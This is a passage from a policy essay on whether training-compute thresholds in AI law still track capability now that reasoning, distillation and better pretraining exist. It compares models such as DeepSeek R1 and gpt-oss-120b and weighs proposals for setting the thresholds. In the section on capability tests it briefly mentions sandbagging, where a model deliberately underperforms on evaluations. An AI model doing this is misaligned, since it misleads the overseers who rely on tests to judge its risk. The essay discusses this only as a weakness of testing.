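The estimate for gpt-oss-120b is less certain and may be too high. The model uses 5.1 billion parameters per token, so by the usual formula the estimated 5 × 10^24 FLOP would be enough for about 160 trillion tokens, roughly 11 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. Reinforcement learning may account for some of the difference, or the chips may have run more slowly than the estimate assumes. OpenAI reported 2.1 million chip-hours of training. Even if the chips had run at their full 16-bit speed of 989 trillion operations per second, they would have performed 7.5 × 10^24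 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold. This total would leave out any compute that OpenAI used to generate training data with larger models, which the EU would count if the data stayed private.

The causes of the improvement can't be separated for this pair. The two models came out more than two years apart, and OpenAI changed the architecture, the training data and the post-training. In its announcement, OpenAI also mentioned techniques informed by o3 and other advanced internal models. This may mean distillation, but OpenAI didn't describe the techniques.

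Ordinary progress in pretraining might be enough to explain the fourfold saving in compute. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of published training recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over that period, better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If those gains multiply to 44 and accumulated steadily, the compute needed would have fallen by a factor of about 4.6 in the 29 months between GPT-4 and gpt-oss-120b.

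Patel and Han used no more than 10^19 FLOP per model, so this is a long extrapolation, but it suggests that a 2025 model with a quarter of GPT-4's compute could have roughly matched GPT-4 without any reasoning training. If so, gpt-oss-120b could have roughly matched GPT-4 without reasoning, and reasoning explains why it did so much better on science questions.

### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

DeepSeek's models allow a cleaner comparison because R1 and V3 share a base model. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The reinforcement learning for R1-Zero added 3.75% in chip-hours, and R1 took somewhat more. V3 and R1 are both well below 10^25 FLOP under any reasonable accounting.

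R1 scored 12 points higher than V3 on GPQA Diamond. Plain models gain about 12 points on that test from a tenfold increase in compute, so R1's compute-equivalent gain is about 11-fold, close to Epoch AI's central estimate of tenfold. On the 2024 AIME mathematics exam, R1 scored 80%, about double V3's 39%. R1's lead was only 7 points on SWE-bench Verified and 5 points on SimpleQA.

Even comparing V3 with R1 doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek had partly distilled V3 from an earlier version of R1, built on an older base model. V3 therefore already had some of the benefits of reasoning training, so the gap between the two models understates its full effect. R1's training also included fine-tuning on examples, and part of its lead comes from writing much longer answers, which use more inference compute.

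Without long reasoning, V3 scored 23 points higher than GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond with about a sixth of the compute. R1 scored 12 points higher than V3. So about two thirds of R1's lead over GPT-4 on this test existed before DeepSeek turned the base model into a dedicated reasoning model. Better data, a more efficient architecture, ordinary post-training and distillation all contributed to that part of the lead, but the published results don't show how much each contributed.

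### Models from 2026

Few developers now publish enough to estimate a new model's training compute. The start-up Magic is an exception, though its result concerns only pretraining. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* reports that Magic's base model matches DeepSeek V4 Pro Base with about 50 times less compute, or around half of what GPT-3's pretraining used. GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, so Magic's model took about 1.6 × 10^23 and DeepSeek's about 8 × 10^24.

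Magic then trained a model with ten times as much compute, about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, for roughly $4 million. It estimates that DeepSeek's recipe would need more than $100 million to produce an equally good base model. At the same price per operation, $100 million buys about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, so DeepSeek's recipe would need about four times the EU threshold to match Magic's model. The comparison is based on how well the models predict text and code, so it doesn't show how they would compare on tasks after post-training.

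Anthropic has disclosed less detail about more capable models. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including ones that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. If GPT-4.5 took about 2 × 10^26 FLOP in early 2025, models below the California and New York thresholds have since clearly overtaken a model above them. McCandlish didn't name the models or give their totals, so it's unclear which, if any, were also below the EU's threshold. He also referred to training runs, whose compute may not match the total that the laws count.

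Cursor's Composer 2.5 was built on a base model below the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold, but Cursor's own training probably took it well past that, so it is not an example of a model below the threshold.

### Faster progress in pretraining

OpenAI's loss data also show that gains after pretraining are only part of the recent progress. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) reports the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of the company's own code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the trend in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), fitting two straight lines to the data for released models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

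The typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token had been growing by about 2% a year, and then grew by about 17% a year. The ratio between these two rates depends on how the trend is fitted. METR's range is 4 to 10, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

A lower loss can come from more compute or from better use of it, and OpenAI's chart doesn't distinguish the two. Raschka would like to see the same data plotted against training FLOP, which would show how far the improvement weakens thresholds. A threshold would reflect the improvement if OpenAI trained larger models, because their legal compute totals would have risen too, but better data or methods would have improved the models without a matching rise.

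The LessWrong user gw, in *gw's Shortform* (2026), offers an explanation that combines both. In gw's account, OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, while its research and supply of chips kept growing. When it solved the problem, two years of improvements arrived together, and several larger runs followed quickly. If so, the break partly reflects a backlog of improvements, and progress shouldn't continue at the same rate.

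The measurement may exaggerate the break. Recent models train on more code, which would lower their loss on a code test even if their general ability improved less. But Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that the choice between code, web text and other material made little difference for open models. The loss of Anthropic's models also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, according to Techkoll's account of METR's update, though the change is less clear than for OpenAI's.

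General capability scores show no matching break in early 2026. METR suggests that models also differ in how well they use many output tokens. Before 2026, OpenAI's models improved mainly at this, while their pretraining loss barely moved. Since then, more of the progress has come from the base models. General capability scores could therefore have kept rising steadily while the causes of the gains changed.

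Ivanov tried to measure the two contributions in 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted this equation, where the score is the Epoch Capabilities Index:

score = a + b × (base model's loss) + c × (release date)

The coefficient c measures how much newer models gain when their base models predict text equally well. It came to 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall, so about 52% of the rate of progress (range 35% to 75%) remains at a fixed loss. Post-training and longer answers are the most likely causes of that half. The other half is associated with better base models, and again the data don't show how much of it came from extra compute.

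### Where the smaller models fall short

Factual recall is the clearest weakness. GPT-4.5 answers 63% of SimpleQA questions correctly, compared with 55% for GPT-5, 30% for R1 and 17% for gpt-oss-120b. The gap between gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.5 is widest on this test, where reasoning should help least. A search tool can make up for much of this, so the weakness matters most when a model works offline or needs a relevant fact that it wouldn't search for.

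On a test of reasoning over long documents, Ruiloba Portilla found that models trained with 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP needed about ten times as many tokens to match models trained with 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP. On harder benchmarks, the larger gpt-oss model gained more from extra tokens than the smaller one, which also suggests that extra tokens may not easily close the gap between smaller and larger models.

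Models below the threshold also remain behind their contemporaries above it. R1 did match GPT-4.5 on science, because GPT-4.5 had no reasoning training. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5 in the same week, and GPT-5, which had both a large base model and reasoning training, scored higher on all three tests in the first table.

### Moving the line

The effect of a gain on a threshold is simple to calculate if the gain is the same at every scale. If plain models once needed compute T to reach some capability, and enhancements save a factor of G, the new requirement is:

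compute now needed = T / G

| Gain | Compute needed for what a plain model could do at 10^25 | Plain model that an enhanced one just below 10^25 would match |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^25 |
| 10 | 10^24 | 10^26 |
| 100 | 10^23 | 10^27 |

With a gain of 10, a model can reach the capability once associated with the EU's upper threshold using 10^24 FLOP, and a model just below that threshold would match an unenhanced model at the California and New York thresholds. With a gain of 100, the EU-threshold capability takes 10^23 FLOP, the level at which the Commission begins to treat models as general-purpose. If the enhancement adds 20% to training compute, as it might for an early reasoning model, reaching that capability with a gain of 10 takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

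A gain of 3 roughly corresponds to the part of the early reasoning gain that stays in the model's parameters. A gain of 10 is the central estimate for reasoning as a whole on science and mathematics. A gain of 100 is at the top of Epoch AI's range for reasoning alone, but it is less extreme as a total over several years. If better pretraining cut the compute needed by a factor of 4.6 between GPT-4 and gpt-oss-120b, and reasoning cut it by another factor of 10, the combined saving would be a factor of 46, assuming the two don't overlap. The saving on factual recall is far smaller and barely moves the line.

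This calculation can easily count longer thinking twice. Epoch AI measured its gain of 10 on models that were already writing long answers, and attributed about half of that gain, a factor of 3.2, to the length of the answers. Multiplying 10 by another 3.2 for longer thinking gives 32 and moves the line to 3.1 × 10^23, when the evidence supports only 10^24.

Only thinking beyond the length used in the original tests should count as an addition. Ruiloba Portilla reports that 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference compute replace one order of magnitude of training compute. At that rate, letting the model write ten times as many tokens as it did in those tests is worth a further factor of about 5, for a total of about 50, provided the model hasn't reached its plateau. An estimate that separates training from longer answers would instead start with the factor of 3.2 for training and count the full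 effect of the longer answers once.

### If models above the line improve as well

The main objection to these calculations is that developers can apply the same enhancements to larger models. Suppose one model is trained with 10^24 FLOP and another with 10^26. If the enhancements help each model as much as ten times more training compute would, the two perform like unenhanced models trained with 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP. The larger model is still ahead by a factor of 100, and a threshold between the two still separates the stronger model from the weaker.

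Ruiloba Portilla's comparison of models at equal numbers of tokens supports this, since the models with more training compute generally led. Davidson (2026) notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that the benefit of many methods grows with scale, so the larger models may gain even more. If the 10^26 model gained a factor of 20 while the smaller one gained a factor of 10, the ratio between them would double.

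Developers don't give all their models the same post-training. OpenAI applied its new post-training to a smaller model first because that was quicker, and for a time its largest model was not its best. Differences between companies further weaken the link between compute and capability. xAI's Grok 4 had more pretraining than any earlier model, according to Transformer, and a lot of RL, but it was not clearly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Training compute therefore ranks models fairly well within a generation and a company, and less well across them.

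The objection also doesn't change the smaller model's calculated capability. In the example, the 10^24 model can now do what once took a 10^25 model, whatever happens to the larger one. Whether that matters depends on the purpose of the threshold.

If a threshold is meant to identify the most advanced models of the day, what matters is how models rank against each other. The EU's AI Act uses its threshold this way, presuming that models above 10^25 FLOP have capabilities on a par with the most advanced ones. Such a threshold still works when smaller models improve, as long as the most advanced models remain above it. McCandlish's statement suggests that this may already not be true of the 10^26 thresholds in California and New York. Even if compute correlated perfectly with capability, a threshold couldn't single out the best models if they all fell below it.

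If a threshold is meant to catch any model capable of a particular harm, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, a model's absolute capability matters, not its rank among other models. Someone who can do the damage with a model trained on 10^24 FLOP doesn't need a better one, so the existence of stronger models above the threshold doesn't make the weaker one safer. Post-training and inference-time techniques improve performance less on tasks that require obscure knowledge than on reasoning or programming, so they weaken the threshold less for harms that depend on such knowledge.

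A ban on large training runs depends even more on the absolute level of capability that a given amount of compute produces. The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has proposed an international agreement that would prohibit runs above 10^24 FLOP. If post-training and inference-time gains were equivalent to ten times the training compute, a model trained at that limit could match one trained with 10^25 FLOP without those gains. How models rank against each other would not matter, because no larger models would exist.

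Thresholds are also meant to spare small companies and universities, and for that purpose the cost of a training run matters more than the capability of the resulting model. At the prices Magic reports, 10^25 FLOP costs about $26 million, so a developer with $3 million to spend stays exempt, as legislators intended. But with a tenfold gain, $3 million now buys the capability that once cost $26 million. The exemption still protects the same developers, but it now also covers stronger models than legislators had in mind.

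## Can thresholds be adjusted to take these gains into account?

Legislators could lower the threshold, count post-training compute separately, include inference compute in the total, or base duties on something other than compute. These changes address different gains. For example, lowering the threshold can offset a gain whose size is roughly known, but it does nothing about a scaffold that someone builds two years after a model's release.

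### A lower line with a safety margin

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, defend training compute as a first filter. It is an easy test for identifying models that deserve closer evaluation, and the results of that evaluation determine which safeguards the developer needs. They compare this to the US Environmental Protection Agency's ecological reviews, in which a full risk assessment starts only if contamination exceeds a set concentration.

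Since people use models in their enhanced form, Heim and Koessler want regulators to set the threshold according to what models can do after post-training. They also suggest a safety buffer of "an order of magnitude or so" for post-training techniques that don't exist yet. If models with today's post-training become dangerous at compute T, and the regulator chooses a margin M, then:

threshold = T / M

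The threshold still covers every dangerous model as long as new techniques bring a gain no larger than M. Suppose a regulator decided in mid-2024 that the danger started at 10^26 FLOP and set the threshold at 10^25, leaving a tenfold margin. The first reasoning models followed that September. Their roughly tenfold gain on science and mathematics came on top of ordinary post-training, so it is the kind of improvement the margin was meant to cover, and on those subjects it has used up the whole margin by itself.

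On a broader capability index, o3's 22-point lead over GPT-4o corresponded to a gain of 14 to 160 times, so a tenfold margin would have been too small even at the low end. On factual recall, most of the margin would remain. The margin also wasn't meant to cover better pretraining, which Heim and Koessler would handle by updating the threshold. If pretraining progress adds a factor of 4.6, as it may have between GPT-4 and gpt-oss-120b, the threshold in this example would have to be about 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

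Heim and Koessler thought post-training enhancements were unlikely to let a model "leapfrog" to the level of models pretrained with orders of magnitude more compute, partly because some enhancements work better on larger models. This prediction has been inaccurate about absolute capability on some tests, since R1 matched GPT-4.5 on difficult science questions with perhaps a sixtieth of the compute. It has been more accurate about how models rank when they all have the same enhancements.

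A lower threshold covers more developers. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, which they call optimistic, the compute for a 10^25 FLOP training run costs about $7 million, so a threshold of 10^24 would cover runs costing about $700,000. The compute available per dollar also doubles about every two years. Heim and Koessler describe a threshold below the level of the leading models as very cautious and the most likely to burden developers of harmless models. They think stricter requirements call for a higher threshold, which suggests that a low threshold should trigger only light duties, such as notifying the regulator.

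This cost is already a political issue in the United States. In October 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to Anthropic's draft federal bill, which would treat models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that he said the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and reports that he argued large companies could absorb the costs more easily than small ones.

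The gap may be much smaller than a factor of 100 for many leading models. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP. The bill also appears to use compute mainly as a filter. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

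Heim and Koessler also consider thresholds that move automatically, for instance by staying an order of magnitude below the model with the most training compute. Such a threshold would keep identifying the largest models because it rises as the largest training runs grow. But a law meant to catch every model capable of a particular harm would need a threshold that falls as methods improve. Better pretraining reduced the compute needed by an estimated 44-fold between 2019 and 2025, or about 1.9-fold a year. A threshold lowered at that rate would fall from 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP in three years. A steady schedule would still not have accounted for the sudden gain from reasoning.

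### A separate line for post-training

Adding a small RL run to a model's total training compute barely changes the total. DeepSeek's RL for R1-Zero took 3.75% as many chip-hours as pretraining V3, which used 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The RL run therefore used about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP if the chips ran equally efficiently in both stages, or about half that if they were half as efficient during RL. A separate threshold for RL compute could cover such runs.

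In his Forethought paper, Ord suggests keeping a threshold at 10^26 FLOP of pretraining and adding a lower one, at perhaps 10^24, for models whose post-training enables them to benefit from large amounts of inference. Neither threshold would count post-training compute. The lower one would cover R1 and gpt-oss-120b, which are both below the EU's upper threshold. Ord thought the rule would be more complex and leave "fewer bright lines".

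The boundary has become harder to draw since Ord wrote. DeepSeek partly distilled V3 from a reasoning model, so even a model without a dedicated reasoning mode may have learned to use extra inference. Most leading developers now train their models to reason, so the exception would cover most new models. Ord's rule would then work almost like a general threshold of 10^24 FLOP and have the drawbacks of any low threshold.

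The international agreement proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team counts post-training compute. According to Ruiloba Portilla, it would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require declaration, approval and oversight for those above 10^22, and prohibit post-training runs above 10^23 whatever the size of the base model. The post-training limit would presumably matter most for models that already exist, since a ban on new pretraining wouldn't affect them.

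Earlier proposals for separate thresholds used much higher numbers. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes one for fine-tuning in California's vetoed SB 1047. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported in 2025 that the European Commission's AI Office had outlined a fixed threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP for companies that modify someone else's model. The table compares these thresholds with the compute used in two actual post-training efforts, regardless of whether each rule would have applied to the model.

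| Line | FLOP | R1-Zero's RL, at most about 1.2 × 10^23 | Cursor's work on Composer 2.5, about 3.3 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed treaty | 10^23 | Roughly at the line | 330 times the line |
| AI Office outline | 3.3 × 10^24 | Far below | 10 times the line |
| SB 1047 | 3 × 10^25 | Far below | Roughly at the line |

Only the treaty's post-training limit is low enough to affect a reasoning run like DeepSeek's, and even that limit might permit it. R1's compute-equivalent gain over V3 on science questions was a factor of about 11, so a developer within both treaty limits could still get much of the early gain from reasoning. Lowering the post-training limit further would help only a little, because at the rough exchange rates given earlier, a tenfold change in RL compute is worth a 2- to 5-fold change in pretraining compute.

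Distillation would also stay below such a limit. Fine-tuning a 30-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of a stronger model's reasoning takes 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP, about a fiftieth of the treaty's post-training limit. A separate post-training limit therefore restricts the developer that discovers a reasoning ability through RL more than the one that copies it.

Heim and Koessler, by contrast, would count only pretraining compute. They give three reasons: the established scaling laws relate performance to pretraining compute; post-training usually takes about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and took 14% in the largest language-model case they knew of; and downstream developers fine-tune the same model so often that recounting each time would be impractical. The second reason no longer holds for some models, since Cursor used several times as much compute on Composer 2.5 as Moonshot had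 used on the base model. The third is still a reasonable objection, but a separate threshold for post-training compute would answer much of it, because a company fine-tuning a model with 10^20 FLOP could see at once that it was far below 10^23.

### Adding inference to the measure

Ord's rule of thumb for combining training and inference could in principle become a legal measure. A regulator would calculate a score, E:

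E = log10(C) + 0.7 × log10(I / I₀)

C is training compute, I is the inference compute used for an answer, and I₀ is the compute for an ordinary short answer. Suppose the law applied to anything with a score above 26, which corresponds to a plain model trained with 10^26 FLOP. The hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model from the first section took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, so it starts at 24.95. It can add 1.05 before it reaches 26:

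log10(I / I₀) = 1.05 / 0.7 ≈ 1.5

I / I₀ ≈ 31

If an ordinary answer is 500 tokens long, the model crosses the threshold when it writes about 16,000 tokens. This number depends heavily on the weight. It rises to about 62,000 with a weight of 0.5 and falls to about 5,600 with a weight of 1.

In this example, the same parameters are below the threshold at one setting and above it at another. Ord's main objection is that current thresholds regulate "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects", whereas a combined rule would depend on what each user does. A developer could not know before release whether its model would exceed the threshold. If it published the parameters, nobody could enforce a limit on how long the model reasons. Measuring total inference across all customers wouldn't help either, because that would single out popular models rather than ones used intensively on a hard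 problem.

A regulator could avoid the dependence on users by assuming that someone will use as much inference as is useful. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) estimate that the useful range is 1.45 orders of magnitude for repeated sampling when answers are hard to check. The inference term is then 0.7 × 1.45 ≈ 1 for every model, and the combined rule becomes an ordinary training threshold set ten times lower. Heim and Koessler's safety margin is also tenfold, so it can't cover both the extra inference and an equally large gain from better training.

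They estimated that for tasks whose answers are easy to check, extra inference compute could replace three orders of magnitude of training compute. A worst-case threshold for those tasks would fall from 10^25 to 10^22 FLOP, which is a tenth of the EU's lower threshold.

Theory gives some support to the form of the equation but not to a single weight. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) models reasoning as a search through a network of skills. This approach reproduces the observed pattern that accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. It also reproduces the finding that the best way to use inference compute depends on the task's difficulty and the AI model's ability. A weight that suits school mathematics may therefore be wrong for planning a cyberattack.

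Effective compute, which adjusts training compute by measured performance, would avoid the need to choose a weight. Heim and Koessler think a standard version based on a fixed basket of benchmarks could one day become the "GDP per capita" of AI. For now they advise regulators not to use it, because researchers haven't agreed on which tests to include, when to run them, or which prompting techniques to allow. They think it is better suited to companies, which can use it to decide when a model in training needs another round of safety tests.

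### Hooker's objection

The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker made the best-known case against compute thresholds in 2024. As Ansari summarises it, she called them shortsighted because they ignore improvements made when a model is used and rely on a stable relationship between training compute and capability that the evidence doesn't support. In her view, risk doesn't rise consistently with compute either, since much of the risk depends on how people use a model. She also warned that thresholds could quickly become obsolete.

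Heim and Koessler accept much of this. They call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk because compute is only loosely related to prediction error, prediction error to capability, and capability to risk. But they argue that Hooker misjudges what thresholds are for and how existing laws use them, since a filter that leads to further tests can tolerate errors that would be unacceptable in a final verdict.

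Their other reply is that a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before there is any model to test, so it can protect the model against theft during training. A cloud company can also check the figure without seeing the developer's code or data. Their ratings of the main alternatives reflect this trade-off.

| Measure | Link to risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of evading it | Available before training |
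|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes |
| Capability tests | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No |
| Effective compute | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | No |

The point about timing is sound, but it justifies having an early filter, not any particular number. Further tests can show that a weak model above the threshold is harmless, so its developer can drop the extra precautions, but nobody has to test a dangerous model below the threshold. Reasoning and more efficient pretraining mostly increase this second kind of error. Heim and Koessler expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual, which would give regulators time to adjust, but the first reasoning models arrived within months of their paper.

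### Capability tests at full strength

Capability tests can account for every kind of gain, as long as testers give the model the same resources its users will have. A test in a basic scaffold with a short token limit can be badly misleading, as the earlier results on ARC-AGI-3 and the cybersecurity exercises suggest.

In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi proposes three additions to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Providers would declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set for a single call, run their tests for dangerous capabilities at that budget, and keep records of the model's reasoning in high-risk uses. He gives the example of a cybersecurity agent whose base model is below the compute threshold and passes its safety tests at a standard budget. With web search and a place to run code, the agent can look up newly published vulnerabilities, try attacks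 and revise them.

A limit per call wouldn't limit the total inference such an agent can use, since one task may involve hundreds of calls, so a realistic test would need a budget for the whole task. Caparelli Piochi also accepts that providers of open-weight models can't enforce a budget and could only describe one in the model's documentation. His reforms don't cover distillation either. He would handle it by requiring developers to disclose where a model's training data came from.

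Heim and Koessler list general weaknesses of capability tests. Small changes in a prompt can change the result, and failing to find an ability doesn't prove the model lacks it. A company could choose tests that its model does badly on. The company could also make the model underperform deliberately, or the model could do so itself, which researchers call sandbagging. Thorough testing also takes a lot of work. Heim and Koessler would test a model with its enhancements and repeat the tests periodically, but not for every minor variant.

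Of these measures, only periodic tests can catch gains from a new scaffold after a model's release, but they still require a rule for choosing which models to test. Running a short set of standard benchmarks on every model above a much lower compute threshold could identify those models cheaply, although Heim and Koessler warn that simple tests may be easy to game.

### Developers, designation and deployers

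Duties could instead depend on the company. California and New York already use revenue, but only to decide which developers above the 10^26 FLOP line have the heaviest duties, so the revenue test adds no developers below that line. A trigger based on the company alone would not depend on how the company divides compute between pretraining, RL and synthetic data. If the trigger used total research compute, it would also count the experiments that current thresholds leave out, which use most of that compute.

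Capable models are getting cheaper, as Magic's $4 million base model shows, and this weakens a company-based rule. A trigger high enough to exempt ordinary start-ups would also exempt a start-up with an unusually capable model. The rule also wouldn't automatically apply to anyone who downloaded or stole a model's parameters.

Thresholds could also be based on the number of users. The EU's Digital Services Act already does this, placing special duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Heim and Koessler find that user numbers track the risk of accidents fairly well, since more people are affected when a widely used model fails. But regulators can't know the number before release, and it is a poor guide to what a thief could do with a model. Heim and Koessler suggest using it alongside compute rather than as a replacement.

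A regulator can also designate models individually, as the EU already allows for models below 10^25 FLOP. The criteria include the number of parameters, the quality of the data and the model's reach, which the law presumes to be high if at least 10,000 business users in the EU have registered. This lets the Commission respond to a model like R1 without changing the threshold for everyone. The drawback is that a developer can't calculate in advance whether officials will designate its model. Heim and Koessler found it unclear what the Act means by capabilities or impact "equivalent" to those of the most advanced models.

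Rules for deployers, the companies that run a model for users, come closest to addressing the inference compute that training thresholds leave out. Ansari classifies 20 technical mechanisms for monitoring, checking or restricting how people use models, and finds that major providers already have commercial technology for 15 of them. But he rates none of the mechanisms adequate against a state-level deployer with strong capabilities. Users who fine-tune a model can also remove any restrictions built into it.

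One proposal is to make cloud companies verify their customers' identities, much as banks do. Ansari points out that this is easier for training, where a few large customers book long jobs, than for inference, where software may send huge numbers of small requests. Monitoring those requests also intrudes more on privacy and doesn't cover people who run an open model on their own hardware. Deployment rules can therefore supplement a threshold for models offered through a provider, but they can't replace one for models whose parameters are public.

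### The EU's review of its number

The EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend its thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and to add benchmarks and other indicators. It lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. Heim and Koessler point out that these reasons differ. Better algorithms let a model trained with 10^25 FLOP do more, which is a reason to lower the threshold if the aim is to catch a fixed level of capability. Cheaper hardware is a reason to raise it, because it changes only who can afford that much compute.

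So far, the political pressure has mostly been to raise the EU threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex in July 2025 that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. The Commission planned to brief member states in September on updating it. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision together with a way for companies to rebut the classification. In comments published by Pinsent Masons in 2025, a speaker said that large numbers of models had probably passed the threshold, while DeepSeek had shown that developers could reach frontier capabilities with less compute. The speaker favoured adjusting the number and adding capability benchmarks.

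In October 2025, the Commission's Joint Research Centre published a study on how to keep the threshold up to date. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose reviewing the threshold regularly, with ongoing assessments from regulators and expert groups to support the reviews. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note from February 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk. This puts the simpler change first, although the criteria are the part of the law that deals with capable models below the threshold.

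Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still hadn't committed to a change by April, and expected tens of models to pass 10^25 FLOP in the following months. The consolidated text of July 2026 kept the threshold at 10^25. Raising it to 10^26 would relieve the developers of many of those models, but with a tenfold gain from reasoning, a model just below the new threshold could match one trained with 10^27 FLOP that doesn't use reasoning. A lower threshold for notification and basic tests and a higher one for the more expensive duties could ease this conflict.
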